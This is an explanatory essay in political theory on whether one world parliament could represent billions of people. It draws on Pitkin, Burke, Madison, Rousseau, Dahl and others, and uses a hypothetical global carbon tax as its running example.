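# Can one governing body represent billions of people? Representation, accountability and value differences at global scale

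## What it means to represent people, and what changes as their number grows

Political representation means that some people act in government for others who are absent. Every large democracy depends on it, because millions of citizens cannot meet in one room, and political philosophers have argued for centuries over how many people it can cover. The largest case would be a single governing body with authority to make binding decisions for everyone in the world, on some or all matters. No such body exists, and states instead handle their common problems through treaties, shared rules and organisations such as the United Nations, an arrangement scholars call global governance.

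The most familiar design for a single governing body is a world parliament elected by the world's people. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so each member of a 1,000-seat chamber would represent 8.3 million. Austria, with roughly 9 million people, elects 183 members to its lower house, so one member of the world parliament would represent nearly as many people as all 183 do together. Whether one person could represent that many depends on what representing people involves, and theorists use the word in several senses.

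### The senses of representation

Much of the modern debate starts from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin studied how people ordinarily use the word "representation" and took its core meaning to be making present something that is absent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she found four "views" of representation, one of which has two halves, and most of them come with their own test of a good representative. A single vote can show how these tests differ. Suppose the world chamber votes on a tax of $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted anywhere, and one member's constituency includes a coalfield, a port and a low-lying delta where farmers fear floods.

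Authorisation concerns how the member came by her seat. If her 8.3 million constituents chose her in a fair election, or through another accepted procedure such as a lottery, she may vote in their name. Accountability concerns whether those constituents can later learn how she voted, demand her reasons, and remove or punish her. Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, points out that accountability can mean giving an account or facing a sanction, and that one can happen without the other. The member could explain her vote to all 8.3 million people in one broadcast, but getting enough of them to notice a bad vote and act on it looks harder. Authorisation and accountability make up what Pitkin called the formal view. She held that this view contains no standard for conduct in office, so a member can win her seat fairly, face the voters on schedule and still vote badly on the tax.

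Descriptive representation is likeness between a body's members and the population, in traits or in opinions. In a world chamber of 1,000 members, a group needs 8.3 million people to earn one seat in proportion to its numbers, and Iceland's 400,000 people would earn about a twentieth of one. Icelanders might find a member elected elsewhere who took up their cause, which Mansbridge calls surrogate representation, but they could not vote her out. Pitkin distrusted likeness as a basis for representation. She thought people should pick representatives for what they do, and that a theory built on resemblance leaves no room for holding anyone to account. Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher, added that likeness is always partial. For example, a Latino representative may speak for straight Latinos and leave out gay and lesbian ones. Young traced this problem to the general difficulty of one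 person representing many, so it already exists in a town council and can hardly be smaller in a constituency of 8.3 million.

A representative may also stand for people as a symbol, as a monarch stands for a country. The test is whether the people accept her in that role. There is no obvious limit to how many people she can symbolise, since one head of state can symbolise a nation of hundreds of millions. But the coal miners may well not identify with a distant world chamber.

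Pitkin's remaining view, and the one she cared about most, is acting for others, which means doing things on their behalf that serve their interests. This is hard to do on the carbon tax, because the tax may protect the delta farmers and put the miners out of work, while the port's workers could gain or lose depending on what happens to shipping. The member then has to construct "the interest of the constituency" out of conflicting interests.

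Whether one person can represent 8.3 million depends on what "represent" means. Almost any number of people can authorise a representative, and one person can symbolically stand for them all. How closely a chamber resembles the population depends on how many seats it has. The serious dispute about size is over whether a representative can be accountable to so many people and act for them, and it depends partly on an older disagreement about whose judgment a representative should follow.

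### Delegates and trustees

A representative can act as a delegate, who follows the instructions of the people who sent her, or as a trustee, who follows her own view of what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the delegate position chiefly with James Madison, a framer of the United States constitution, and the trustee position with Edmund Burke. Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them "not his industry only, but his judgment".

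The delegate's rule is harder to apply than it sounds. If her constituency favours the carbon tax by 52 to 48 per cent and she votes yes, she votes against the wishes of about 4 million people, more than the population of many countries. The rule is even harder to follow outside of voting. Pitkin asked how a representative could be expected to deliberate or bargain as if she were several hundred thousand people. Constituents' instructions also rarely cover late amendments, so the delegate may not know whether they would want her to accept a $40 rate in exchange for a fund to retrain miners.

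A trustee needs some account of whose good she is judging. For Burke, it was the good of the whole nation. He described Parliament as the assembly of "one nation, with one interest, that of the whole", not a "congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests". As Pitkin reads him, he also believed that a society contains a few broad, fixed, mostly economic interests, such as the mercantile and the agricultural, which exist apart from what any individual wants. Birmingham elected no members to Parliament in his day, but Burke thought it was represented because Bristol elected members and shared its trading interest.

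If Burke was right about interests, a population of 8.3 billion is much less of an obstacle to representation. A world chamber would need competent spokesmen for coal, shipping, farming, low-lying coasts and perhaps a few dozen other interests, and it would hardly matter how many people shared each one. The modern political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer argue similarly that bodies such as the World Trade Organization affect far too many people to include them all in deliberation, and that these bodies are better understood as representing discourses, meaning shared ways of framing an issue. A debate on the carbon tax might need one voice each for cheap energy in poor countries, the rights of future generations, national sovereignty and a fairly small number of other discourses.

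Representing interests or discourses rather than individuals has serious drawbacks. Burke combined it with the belief that most people cannot govern themselves and need a natural elite to govern them. It also gives individuals no say over which interest or discourse is theirs. Most later thinkers have held that people's interests are at least partly what those people say they are. On that view, interests are numerous and changeable, and 8.3 million constituents will have a great many of them.

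Few real representatives are purely delegates or purely trustees. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argues that this contrast combines three separate choices: whether a lawmaker aims at the good of everyone or of a part, whether she relies on her own judgment or someone else's, and how much she responds to the prospect of punishment, usually losing the next election. A member could aim at the good of the whole world, defer to her constituents' opinion about what that good requires, and care little about re-election. At global scale the choice of aim matters most, because a chamber of 1,000 members who each pursue the good of their own 8.3 million constituents is what Burke called a congress of ambassadors.

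Pitkin herself held that a representative must act in her constituents' interest and respond to their wishes, so that serious and lasting conflict between them does not arise. Mansbridge offers a practical way to achieve this: voters can select someone who already wants what they want, rather than watch a representative closely and punish her lapses. Both proposals look workable when constituents broadly agree. When the miners and the delta farmers want opposite things, any representative will be in lasting conflict with some of them, whichever theory she holds.

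### Why the losers should obey

The miners who lose the vote still have to pay the tax, and they may reasonably ask why. Legitimacy is a body's right to rule, as distinct from people's belief that it has that right. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf holds that an argument for democratic legitimacy must establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when they go against one's own preferences. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) finds two sources for this duty in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from participation, so people should obey because the decision grew out of the preferences they expressed. Output legitimacy comes from results, so people should obey because the decision serves their common interest and deals with problems they could not solve individually, through markets,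 or through voluntary cooperation.

There is a strong case for a global carbon tax if government is judged by its results. Emissions cross borders, so a country that taxes its own can still suffer from everyone else's. Scharpf describes the general problem as a loss of congruence between the people who make a decision and the people who live with it. His example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could raise unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for those rates. A larger unit of government would include both groups.

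The same enlargement does damage on the input side. Scharpf notes that centralising a decision makes it fit people's preferences less well when those preferences differ and the policy must be uniform. Take two countries of equal size, one where 70 per cent want a high tax and one where 70 per cent want a low tax. If each decides for itself, 70 per cent of all the people get the rate they voted for. If they decide together on one rate, only half of them do. The loss comes from the difference between the two populations, so there would be none if 70 per cent of each wanted the high tax.

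The choice of decision rule sharpens the tension. Requiring everyone's consent gives the best input legitimacy, since people who have agreed can hardly complain, but it lets any holdout block the tax. Majority rule does better on output because it allows decisions to be made. Yet Scharpf argues that a majority's preferences bind the minority only if the majority gives some weight to the minority's welfare. He says this presupposes a shared "we-identity" among the people governed, which he regards as a logically necessary condition of democratic legitimacy. One of the main disagreements between supporters and opponents of world government is whether humanity has such an identity or could acquire one.

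The political scientist Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput" to these two sources. Throughput is the quality of the process between the vote and the result: how efficient, open and accountable it is, and whether officials consult the people affected. Miners who could follow the hearings and trace the revenue might have some reason to accept a tax they had opposed.

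International organisations make a growing share of international law, and the legal scholar Samantha Besson argues that they do so with too little democratic representation of the peoples bound by it. In *Democratic Representation within International Organizations* (2022), she observes that peoples without a voice in these organisations increasingly choose to leave them, often under populist governments. Nobody could move out of reach of a body that governed the whole world, and unless its constitution let territories secede, people on the losing side of its decisions could only try to change them from within.

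### Three things that may worsen with scale

People who call the world too large to represent may mean that each representative would serve too many people, that one person's voice would carry too little weight, or that people's values would differ too much.

The number of people per representative is the easiest aspect of representation to measure. Pew Research Center's *The U.S. has the second-highest representation ratio of any democracy* divides the 2025 population of each of 106 democracies by the number of seats in its lower or only chamber. China is not among them, so its figure below is a population of 1.4 billion divided by the roughly 2,850 members of the National People's Congress.

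| Assembly | People per member (2025 populations) |
|---|---|
| San Marino, Grand and General Council | 567 |
| Iceland, Althing | 6,381 |
| Germany, Bundestag | 132,768 |
| China, National People's Congress | about 493,000 |
| United States, House of Representatives | 802,379 |
| India, Lok Sabha | 2,724,402 |
| Hypothetical world chamber of 1,000 | 8,300,000 |

The world chamber would have about three times as many people per representative as India, ten times as many as the United States and sixty times as many as Germany. A low ratio does not by itself let voters hold a government to account. A Chinese deputy represents fewer people than a member of the US House does, but Chinese voters cannot remove the governing party.

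The weight of one voice is a person's share of the total say. With equal votes it is one divided by the population, so in a world electorate that included everybody it would be one in 8.3 billion. In the United States, the ratio and the weight have worsened together. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Population Is Growing, But the House of Representatives Is Same Size* put the ratio at one member for every 209,447 people when the House reached its present 435 seats, more than a century ago. The population has since nearly quadrupled, while the number of seats has stayed the same. A legislature can improve the ratio without changing the weight by adding seats. Doubling the world chamber to 2,000 members would halve the number of people per member to 4.15 million but leave each person's share of the total unchanged. India may soon make a similar change. Shrivastav (2026) reported in *Delimitation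 Bill* that its lower house has voted to grow from 543 seats to 815, which would lower the ratio to about 1.8 million people per member if the bill becomes law.

How much it matters that each person has only a small share of influence depends on how much people's values differ. Someone whose neighbours all want what she wants gets her way even if she has no influence. Values do not necessarily differ more in a larger population. Nearly all of humanity might agree on deflecting an asteroid, while a village of 300 might divide evenly over a wind farm. Scharpf, writing in 1998, listed Belgium among the countries where divisions of language, religion or ethnicity seemed to undermine the legitimacy of majority rule, and the United States among those where similar divisions had much less effect. Yet Belgium has a far smaller population and 78,500 people per lower-house member, about a tenth of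 the American figure, so it should have been easier to represent if size were what mattered.

Size and variety are connected in practice, because extending a government across more of the world brings in more languages, religions and levels of income. Madison thought a large and diverse population gave some protection against faction. By the same reasoning, a world electorate divided in many ways might give no single group a permanent majority.

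How constituencies are drawn also determines whether disagreements are settled in the chamber or by individual members. When the people in a constituency largely agree, their member has clear instructions and can argue for their view in the chamber. A member whose constituents hold a cross-section of opinion has to settle their disagreements herself. Rehfeld has argued against basing constituencies on where people live. A world chamber that followed his advice could put the coal miners of every continent in one constituency and the delta farmers in another, so that each group had a member who knew how to vote on the tax.

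## The view that a population can be too large to represent

Until the late eighteenth century, most writers thought self-government could work only in a town or city. According to the American political scientist Robert Dahl in *On Democracy* (1998), they took popular rule to mean that citizens met and voted on the laws themselves, so representative democracy seemed to them a contradiction in terms. Self-government has since worked in large countries, but some of the arguments for the older view apply to representatives as well as to assemblies of citizens.

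### Montesquieu, Rousseau and Brutus

The French philosopher Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that "it is natural for a republic to have only a small territory." He thought a large republic would contain men rich enough to seek greatness by oppressing their fellow citizens, and that its people would find the public good harder to see than people in a small republic would. But he warned in Book Nine that foreign force destroys small republics, while internal vice destroys large ones. He proposed a federation of small republics that would govern themselves at home and unite in war. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so its supporters cannot use his military argument for size. They have to argue instead that it would prevent wars among its own members or deal with problems such as climate change.

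Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that each citizen's share of power shrinks as the population grows. In a state of 10,000 citizens, each holds a ten-thousandth of the sovereign authority and is wholly subject to the laws. If the population grows to 100,000, each citizen is still wholly subject to the laws, but his vote has a tenth of its former influence over them. Rousseau concluded that "the larger the State, the less the liberty". By his reckoning, a member of a world electorate of 8.3 billion would have about one twenty-fourth of the say that an American has in the United States.

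Rousseau also thought that as a state grows, individual wills have less in common with the general will, the will of the people as a body. The government then needs more force to keep people obedient. That force gives officials more opportunities for abuse, so the people need more power to restrain the government, even though each of them has less control over it. He also believed that a government becomes weaker as more officials share in it, so he wanted fewer rulers for larger populations. As a general rule, he matched democracy with small states, aristocracy with medium-sized ones and monarchy with large ones. He admitted that these relationships can't be worked out with mathematical precision and that population size is only one cause among many.

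The arithmetic is correct, but a smaller share of the vote does not always mean less liberty. A citizen of a small state has a large say in its decisions but none in its neighbours' decisions, which may affect her just as much. *Cosmopolitan Democracy and its Critics* (Archibugi, 2004) gives the example of France's nuclear tests at Mururoa in the 1990s. French voters had a say over the tests, but people elsewhere in the South Pacific faced the environmental risk without one, so even one vote in 8.3 billion would have given them more say than they had.

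Rousseau was writing about citizens who make their own laws. An American opponent of the proposed United States Constitution, writing as Brutus, applied the argument to representative government. In *Brutus, no. 1* (1787), he argued that representatives must know their constituents' minds and be honest enough to declare them. The country had nearly three million people and room for more than ten times as many. He thought a legislature large enough to know all their views would be too large to do business, and a smaller one would put sovereignty in the hands of a few.

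Brutus expected accountability to fail as well. People in Georgia and New Hampshire would not know what each other thought, so they could not act together to replace their representatives. They would hear little of what the legislature did and would come to distrust it. Without their confidence, the government would have to enforce its laws with an army. Madison does not explain in his argument about faction how voters so far apart could coordinate.

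Americans were able to act together to change their government by forming parties. The United States now has about 349 million people, more than a hundred times as many as Brutus counted, and its voters regularly remove the party in power. Dahl recounts that in the 1790s Madison and Thomas Jefferson had to win elections across the whole country to unseat the governing Federalists. In less than a decade, they and their allies built a party organised down to the smallest voting precincts. A Georgian who wanted a change of government could then vote for the same party as people in New Hampshire without having to know what they thought. A world electorate would need something similar, but parties now compete for office almost entirely within countries.

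### Dahl and Tufte's trade-off

Dahl and the political scientist Edward Tufte gave the modern version of the argument in *Size and Democracy* (1973). They judged governments by citizen effectiveness, which is the degree to which citizens control what their government decides, and by system capacity, which is the government's ability to give citizens what they collectively want. Small units tend to have more citizen effectiveness, and large units more system capacity. A town of 5,000 could let every resident argue about a carbon tax, but its tax would do almost nothing for the climate. A world chamber could pass a tax large enough to affect the climate, but hardly any individual would have influenced the decision.

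Dahl later called this a fundamental dilemma and saw no way out of it. The history of small republics supports him on capacity. Macedon defeated Athens in 322 BC, and Venice fell to Napoleon without resistance in 1797. Dahl added that a world of only tiny independent units would not last, because a few could unite and conquer the others one by one.

Røiseland and Vabo, who study local government, accept that the trade-off between capacity and control may hold for representative institutions but question it where networks share in governing. Their objection is weaker for a single body that makes binding decisions. The trade-off does not set a maximum population, however. If a problem is large enough, the extra capacity may be worth the loss of control, and how much control people lose is an empirical question. Dahl and Tufte concluded that no one size of government is best for every purpose.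 Their argument is a reason not to give a world body work that a smaller one could do, but it does not show that 8.3 billion people are too many to represent.

### A meeting of 8.3 billion people

Dahl used simple arithmetic to show why large populations cannot govern themselves by assembly. If ten committee members speak for ten minutes each, the meeting lasts an hour and forty minutes. With 10,000 citizens, it lasts about 208 eight-hour days. With 8.3 billion, it would last about 158,000 years without a break.

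Most people do not want to speak. Dahl cites a study of 1,129 meetings in Vermont towns of fewer than 4,500 residents, which found that 19 per cent of eligible voters attended on average and 7 per cent spoke. The few who speak become unofficial representatives of everyone else, though nobody chose them. Dahl thought citizens might reasonably prefer to elect their representatives.

Elected representatives of large populations also lack the time to speak with every constituent. Dahl calculated that a member of the US House who gave ten minutes to each of some 400,000 adult constituents, for eight hours every day of the year, would need more than twenty years. At one minute per person, a representative of 4 million people would need about 33 working years of 2,000 hours, and a member of a 1,000-seat world chamber would need 69.

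Most of this loss of personal contact happens well below world scale, so an American who never meets her representative would notice little difference under the world chamber. If a member spent all 10,000 working hours of a five-year term meeting constituents, she could give each of them about an hour and a half in Iceland, four and a half minutes in Germany, 45 seconds in the United States and about 4 seconds in the world chamber.

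The obvious reply is that representation exists to avoid this meeting. Everyone in the world could join a group of ten, where each person speaks for ten minutes and the group then sends one member to a new group of ten. If all the groups in a round met at the same time, 8.3 billion people would need ten rounds, the last being a single group of about eight, and the talking would take a little more than 16 hours. The United States would need nine rounds, only one fewer than the whole world, because the number of rounds grows far more slowly than the population.

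Real democracies also use interest groups, news media and polls to carry information between voters and representatives. A farmers' union can tell a legislator in one meeting what a million farmers want, and millions of voters can learn from a news report how she voted. A random sample of 1,000 people usually measures opinion to within about three percentage points, whether the population is one city or the whole world. Brutus was therefore wrong to assume that a legislature must keep adding members to know what a growing population thinks.

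Part of the argument still holds despite this reply. Views can change each time someone passes them on, and an ordinary person's opinion might be retold nine times in the chain of small groups. Polls record answers to questions someone else chose, whereas Dahl counts control of the agenda among the requirements of democracy. People who want to raise a neglected issue usually have to organise, and the number they need grows with the population. One per cent of the people is 100 in Rousseau's state of 10,000, about 3.5 million in the United States and 83 million in the world. Coal miners with an international union might organise that many people, but delta farmers who share no language and have little money would find it much harder.

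### Whether international organisations can be democratic

Dahl applied his doubts about size to international bodies in *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), and answered that they cannot be. His argument has four main premises:

1. In a democracy, citizens have effective control over what their government decides.
2. Even in established democracies, citizens have great difficulty controlling foreign policy.
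3. They would find it harder still to control an international organisation.
4. Where citizens lack control, political leaders and officials settle matters by bargaining among themselves.

He concluded that international organisations are "bureaucratic bargaining systems" and should not be called democracies. He extended the point to a world government. It might do useful work, but an ordinary citizen's opportunities to take part in its decisions "would diminish to the vanishing point", in a passage quoted by Koenig-Archibugi (2011), in *Is global democracy possible?*

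Few democrats would reject the premise about control, but they disagree about how much control is enough. Dahl thought the international system would remain below any reasonable threshold of democracy. Archibugi treats democracy as an unfinished process and judges each system by how far it has come. The disagreement is partly about what "democracy" means, since a reformer can accept that a world body would be much less democratic than Denmark and still want to make it more democratic than the United Nations.

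The premise about foreign policy is true, but size may have little to do with it. In small countries as well as large ones, governments negotiate in private, the issues are often remote, and most voters care more about schools and wages. A world parliament would debate some of the same issues in public, as ordinary legislation, which might give voters more control if they paid attention. Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, points out that citizens ignore most issues even in national politics.

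Dahl cited the European Union as evidence that international decisions are even harder for people to control. Although it had elections and a parliament, he thought leaders and officials made its crucial decisions and democratic processes did little more than ratify them. If he was right, electing a world parliament would not be enough to give people control. But the European Union has about 450 million people and India has nearly 1.5 billion, so if the Union is less democratic than India, population size cannot be the main reason.

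Koenig-Archibugi tested the link with size more generally. He asked which conditions have been present in every transition to democracy, rather than which make one more likely. Small or moderate size was not one of them, nor was cultural homogeneity, prosperity or low economic inequality. He judged global democracy unlikely but possible. His test rules out the claim that only small countries can become democracies. It is weaker evidence that the whole world could become one, since the world has more than five times as many people as India.

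The premise about bargaining applies to national governments too. Citizens hand wide discretion to ministers, civil servants and judges, who bargain among themselves, which Dahl called the dark side of representation. But at the national level, regular elections force those leaders to watch public opinion. Keohane (2003), in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, agrees that international institutions will never be democratic, but argues that they can still be accountable. Courts and well-run bureaucracies hold officials to account without elections. Such accountability helps prevent abuse, but it falls short of self-government. For example, an auditor could get a corrupt carbon-tax collector dismissed without giving the miners any influence over the tax.

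Dahl's 1999 argument also applies better to existing organisations than to a world parliament. The economist James Tobin, in *A Comment on Dahl's Skepticism*, found Dahl's pessimism convincing and noted that the members of international institutions are typically states, which differ vastly in population and are not all democratic. Voters, rather than governments, would choose the members of a world parliament. That would help less in countries without free elections, where much of the world's population lives.

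### Whether the argument condemns large countries too

If small shares of influence and a lack of personal contact make a government undemocratic, then India and the United States are undemocratic, as any world government would be. Moravcsik objects to this kind of standard. He argues that no real government meets the ideal of a fully informed and active citizenry, so an international body can be fairly compared only with existing national democracies. He also notes that Dahl criticized large domestic systems, including the American one.

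Dahl had made much the same comparison in 1998, when he asked whether international organisations could achieve popular control anywhere near the level that democratic countries already have. Citizens would need roughly equal opportunities for influence, and about as much interest in international decisions as they now take in national ones. Parties or candidates would have to compete for office across borders, and elected representatives would have to control the international bureaucracy about as well as national representatives control theirs. People would probably also need a common identity for the losers to accept decisions. Large democracies meet these conditions imperfectly, and Dahl thought it highly unlikely that international organisations would meet them all.

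He and Moravcsik therefore disagree mostly about the facts. Moravcsik judges the European Union to be well within the normal range for advanced democracies, because its mandate is limited, its institutions check one another, national governments supervise it and its parliament has gained power. He warns against assuming that the same is true elsewhere. His defence relies heavily on the Union's narrow powers and national governments' control over it, so it would be weaker for a world government with wide authority.

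Dahl's answer exempts large countries from his argument, but it also changes his case against a world government. The obstacle becomes a lack of parties, public debate and common identity, and a large population matters mainly because it makes these harder to build. He expected a supportive political culture to take perhaps many generations to develop. The first American party took less than ten years to form, though its founders already had elected legislatures and a national government. The one condition Koenig-Archibugi found necessary for democracy is some degree of political centralisation, which the world as a whole does not yet have.

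## The view that a world parliament could represent everyone

James Madison thought a large population was an advantage for a republic, whereas Brutus and Rousseau thought it was a disadvantage. Supporters of a world parliament can use much of Madison's reasoning. They also argue that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, even when those decisions are made in another country.

### Madison's argument for a large republic

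In *The Federalist 10*, Madison (1787) argued that the proposed United States would be good at controlling faction. He defined a faction as a group of citizens whose shared passion or interest goes against other people's rights or the lasting good of the community. Voters can defeat a minority faction, but a majority faction can outvote everyone else. Madison saw no way to stop factions from forming short of abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions.

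Madison thought a republic's size would limit the harm factions could do. A small society contains few distinct interests, so one of them will often have a majority. In a larger republic, "you take in a greater variety of parties and interests", and a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing anyone. Even if it does, its members will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. A religious sect might come to dominate one state, but the variety of sects elsewhere would keep it from dominating the union.

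Madison's protection against faction can work at world scale only if no single interest covers more than half of humanity. Nationality and religion appear to meet this condition, since India, the most populous country, has about 18 per cent of the world's people and no religion has much more than a third. Wealth is more of a problem. Madison called the unequal distribution of property the most common and durable source of faction, and only about one person in six lives in a country that the World Bank classes as high-income. The other five could vote to tax the rich countries heavily, and the two sides would disagree about whether this was justice or faction. But the poorer majority would often split, because coal exporters and delta farmers, for example, want different things. Madison's protection depends on such splits. If the same coalition held together on every issue, the same minority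 would keep losing, and the size of the republic would not protect it.

He also relied on the difficulty of organising across a large territory, but modern communications and national parties, including his own, have mostly removed that difficulty. He argued that an oppressive majority has more trouble organising than a fair one because people who know their aims are unjust distrust one another, but oppressive majorities often think they are in the right.

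Madison expected large republics to choose better representatives too. A legislature does not grow in proportion to the population, so a large republic has more good candidates for each seat, and a dishonest candidate has more voters to deceive. But he admitted that with too many electors, a representative becomes "too little acquainted with all their local circumstances and lesser interests". His remedy was to give the great common interests to the national legislature and leave local ones to the states. Nearly all plans for a world parliament divide power in a similar way.

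### A say for everyone affected

Madison's argument shows at most that a very large republic would be safe, but it gives Kenyans and Canadians no reason to join one. The usual reason given is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision is entitled to take part in making it. In *Can there be a global demos?*, List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) trace the principle's constitutional use to 1295, when Edward I of England summoned bishops and abbots to Parliament with the maxim that what touches all should be approved by all.

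The British political theorist David Held made the best-known modern use of the principle. He argued that many decisions that shape people's lives are now made at the global level, so people can keep control over their own lives only if democracy extends to that level too. With Anthony McGrew, he described countries as "overlapping communities of fate", whose fortunes depend increasingly on one another. Daniele Archibugi makes the same point about a single decision, France's nuclear testing at Mururoa.

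Held and Archibugi called their programme cosmopolitan democracy. Both rejected a world state, as Koenig-Archibugi (2024) notes in *The Universal Republic*. Their model lies somewhere between a federation, where citizens elect global bodies whose laws override national ones, and a confederation, where national governments stand between citizens and global bodies and can block measures they dislike. Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss, two American legal scholars, also thought a powerful world government unwise, but proposed that the world's citizens elect a parliament directly.

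The philosopher Robert Goodin argues that because so many policies have effects abroad, the all-affected principle points towards including all of humanity in many decisions. Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, objects that being subject to the same forces does not make people a community. In his view, people share a community of fate when they care about each other's fate and want to share it. Goodin answers that whom we happen to feel attached to is morally arbitrary. He thinks shared history and nationality matter because they entangle people's interests, so other things that entangle people's interests should count too.

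When a decision affects more people than feel they belong together, governments can try to widen people's sense of identity or limit the effects that cross borders, for instance by reducing economic interdependence. List and Koenig-Archibugi warn that neither approach always works. No country can keep its carbon dioxide emissions within its borders, though it can cut some of its trade or financial ties at some economic cost. So the principle makes a good case for deciding some matters globally, but a much weaker one for deciding everything that way. It also leaves open how much say each person should have, and the philosopher Thomas Christiano objects to equal votes where people have very unequal stakes.

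### From an advisory assembly to a legislature

In the 1790s, Anacharsis Cloots, a Prussian who sat in France's revolutionary National Convention, proposed a world republic with a legislature of elected representatives from every part of the globe. Robespierre accused him of preferring to be called a citizen of the world rather than a French citizen, and Cloots was guillotined. The idea was most popular between the 1930s and the 1950s, when Albert Einstein, Jawaharlal Nehru and Winston Churchill all endorsed some form of world government.

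Falk and Strauss published a more cautious plan in *Foreign Affairs* in 2001 and looked back on it 22 years later in *Towards Global Parliament*. Under the plan, 20 to 30 countries from different regions and at different levels of wealth would first sign a treaty on free and fair elections and on how the parliament would be organised. They would not need the United States, Russia or China, which Falk and Strauss expected to stay out. Voters in the founding countries would then elect a parliament with only advisory powers. It could draw attention to neglected problems and give governments, companies and campaign groups a place to work out compromises.

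Next, the parliament would use its position as the only body the world's citizens had elected. Falk and Strauss thought this would draw in other countries and the organised interests that governments depend on. Once businesses and civil society accepted its decisions as legitimate, states could transfer binding authority to it. It could then challenge the rule that states are bound only by laws they have agreed to, which lets them opt out of common efforts on the environment, weapons and human rights.

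Supporters also expect members to behave differently from diplomats. Because members would represent people instead of states, they would feel less obliged to vote along national lines. They would form shifting coalitions around interests and ideology, which Madison's argument depends on. For example, members representing miners in India and Poland might vote together against a carbon tax that other Indian members supported.

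Falk and Strauss based this sequence on the European Parliament, which was mostly advisory in 1958 and now makes law together with the European Union's other institutions. It gained its powers through a series of treaties, despite frequent and often fair criticism. But it developed within a community whose governments had already accepted common binding law, and a parliament founded by 25 scattered countries would have no such community. The three countries that Falk and Strauss expected to stay out have about 1.9 billion people in total, so their absence would leave nearly a quarter of humanity unrepresented.

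Other campaigners would start with an advisory parliamentary assembly inside the United Nations. The General Assembly can create such a body by an ordinary resolution, which no permanent member of the Security Council can veto. National parliaments would choose the assembly's members at first, and countries could move to direct elections when they were ready. Giving the assembly real legislative power would require amending the UN Charter, and two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members, would have to ratify the change. The European Parliament has backed the idea of an assembly, but in 2026 the United Nations still does not have one.

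Falk and Strauss concede that their proposal never came close to success. They blame the rise of nationalism and the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. They still see some openings. For example, they suggest that the United States may become more open to shared institutions if the alternative is a world that China dominates. That is possible, though a declining power could just as well try to keep its veto.

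### What a world parliament would be allowed to decide

These plans rest on subsidiarity, the principle that each decision belongs at the lowest level of government that can handle it. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, find that scholars of global democracy and world government widely agree on it. They illustrate it with the European Union, which generally controls trade while its member countries control education, and in Germany much of that control passes down to the states. A world parliament might set the rate of the carbon tax, while national governments could decide how to spend the revenue and a mining district could run its own retraining scheme.

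It is harder to say where global matters end. Farming, heating and land use all affect the climate, so a parliament with authority over climate could claim a say in most of what governments do. If the parliament or its own court settles disputes over how far that authority extends, the limits on the parliament depend on its own self-restraint.

The American legal scholar Ilya Somin objects that central power in federations tends to grow. The United States constitution lists the powers of Congress, yet federal spending has risen from about 3 per cent of national income in the 1920s to more than 20 per cent today. A world parliament might begin with a carbon tax, move on to farm policy, and then introduce a general income tax to pay for both.

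Federalists reply first that a constitution can entrench the division of powers. Koenig-Archibugi includes this in his "universal republic", a democratic federal world state in which lower levels would take most decisions and the centre could not claim new authority by itself. Entrenchment did not stop the US federal government from growing, so federalists also need to argue that centralisation is not inevitable. Canada's provinces have gained power since the nineteenth century, and Belgium has changed from a unitary state into a federation. Both countries have strong regional or linguistic loyalties, and a world federation would have even more of them.

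Giving a central government more power can also make a country more democratic. Koenig-Archibugi cites research by Francisco Gonzalez and Desmond King, who argue that the weak federal presence in the American South before the New Deal of the 1930s allowed local violations of citizens' rights. In the account he follows, the South did not become fully democratic until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, a federal law.

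This history weakens an argument by Falk and Strauss. They say a world parliament would help protect national democracies, because a would-be despot has great difficulty taking over one town in a country that is democratic at every level. But the South was an undemocratic enclave that lasted for generations under an elected Congress. To prevent the same thing in a member country, a world parliament would need courts and enforcement powers well beyond climate policy. Falk and Strauss also count on the parliament's authority growing over time, so they can't offer Somin much reassurance that its powers would stay limited.

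### Testing the supposed preconditions of democracy

Even a parliament with limited powers might fail if democracy needs conditions that the world lacks. Koenig-Archibugi (2011) counted a condition as unnecessary if at least one country had become democratic without it, and found that democracy does not need a small, homogeneous, prosperous or economically equal population.

His evidence came from other scholars' studies. Steven Fish and Robin Brooks compared 166 countries and found, after controlling for income and other factors, that ethnic, linguistic and religious divisions had no significant effect on democracy. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi used data from 1950 to 1990 and found that countries became democratic at almost any level of income, although richer democracies were more likely to last. A democratic world state could therefore begin in a poor world, but continuing poverty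 would endanger it.

Inequality comes closest to being a real obstacle. It is usually measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has all of it. The coefficient for the whole world was an estimated 64 in 1998. South Africa and Brazil were democracies with coefficients of about 59, and Namibia, Lesotho and Botswana, then the three most unequal countries on record, were all classed as free. Andrew Rose studied the effects of country size using data on more than 200 countries from 1960 to 2000. Larger countries scored somewhat higher on two common measures of democracy and political rights, but size made no significant difference to a third measure, which covered citizens' voice and government accountability.

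A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that a democracy can lack one of these conditions but not several at once. Koenig-Archibugi offers India as a counterexample. When he wrote, India had nearly 1.2 billion people, about a third of whom had recently been living on less than a dollar a day. Its census counted 114 languages, and close to 60 per cent of its electorate had voted in 2009. India's example makes it very hard to maintain that a poor, huge and divided population cannot govern itself democratically. But India had advantages that the world lacks, including a central state that already existed at independence and a national movement that had campaigned for self-government.

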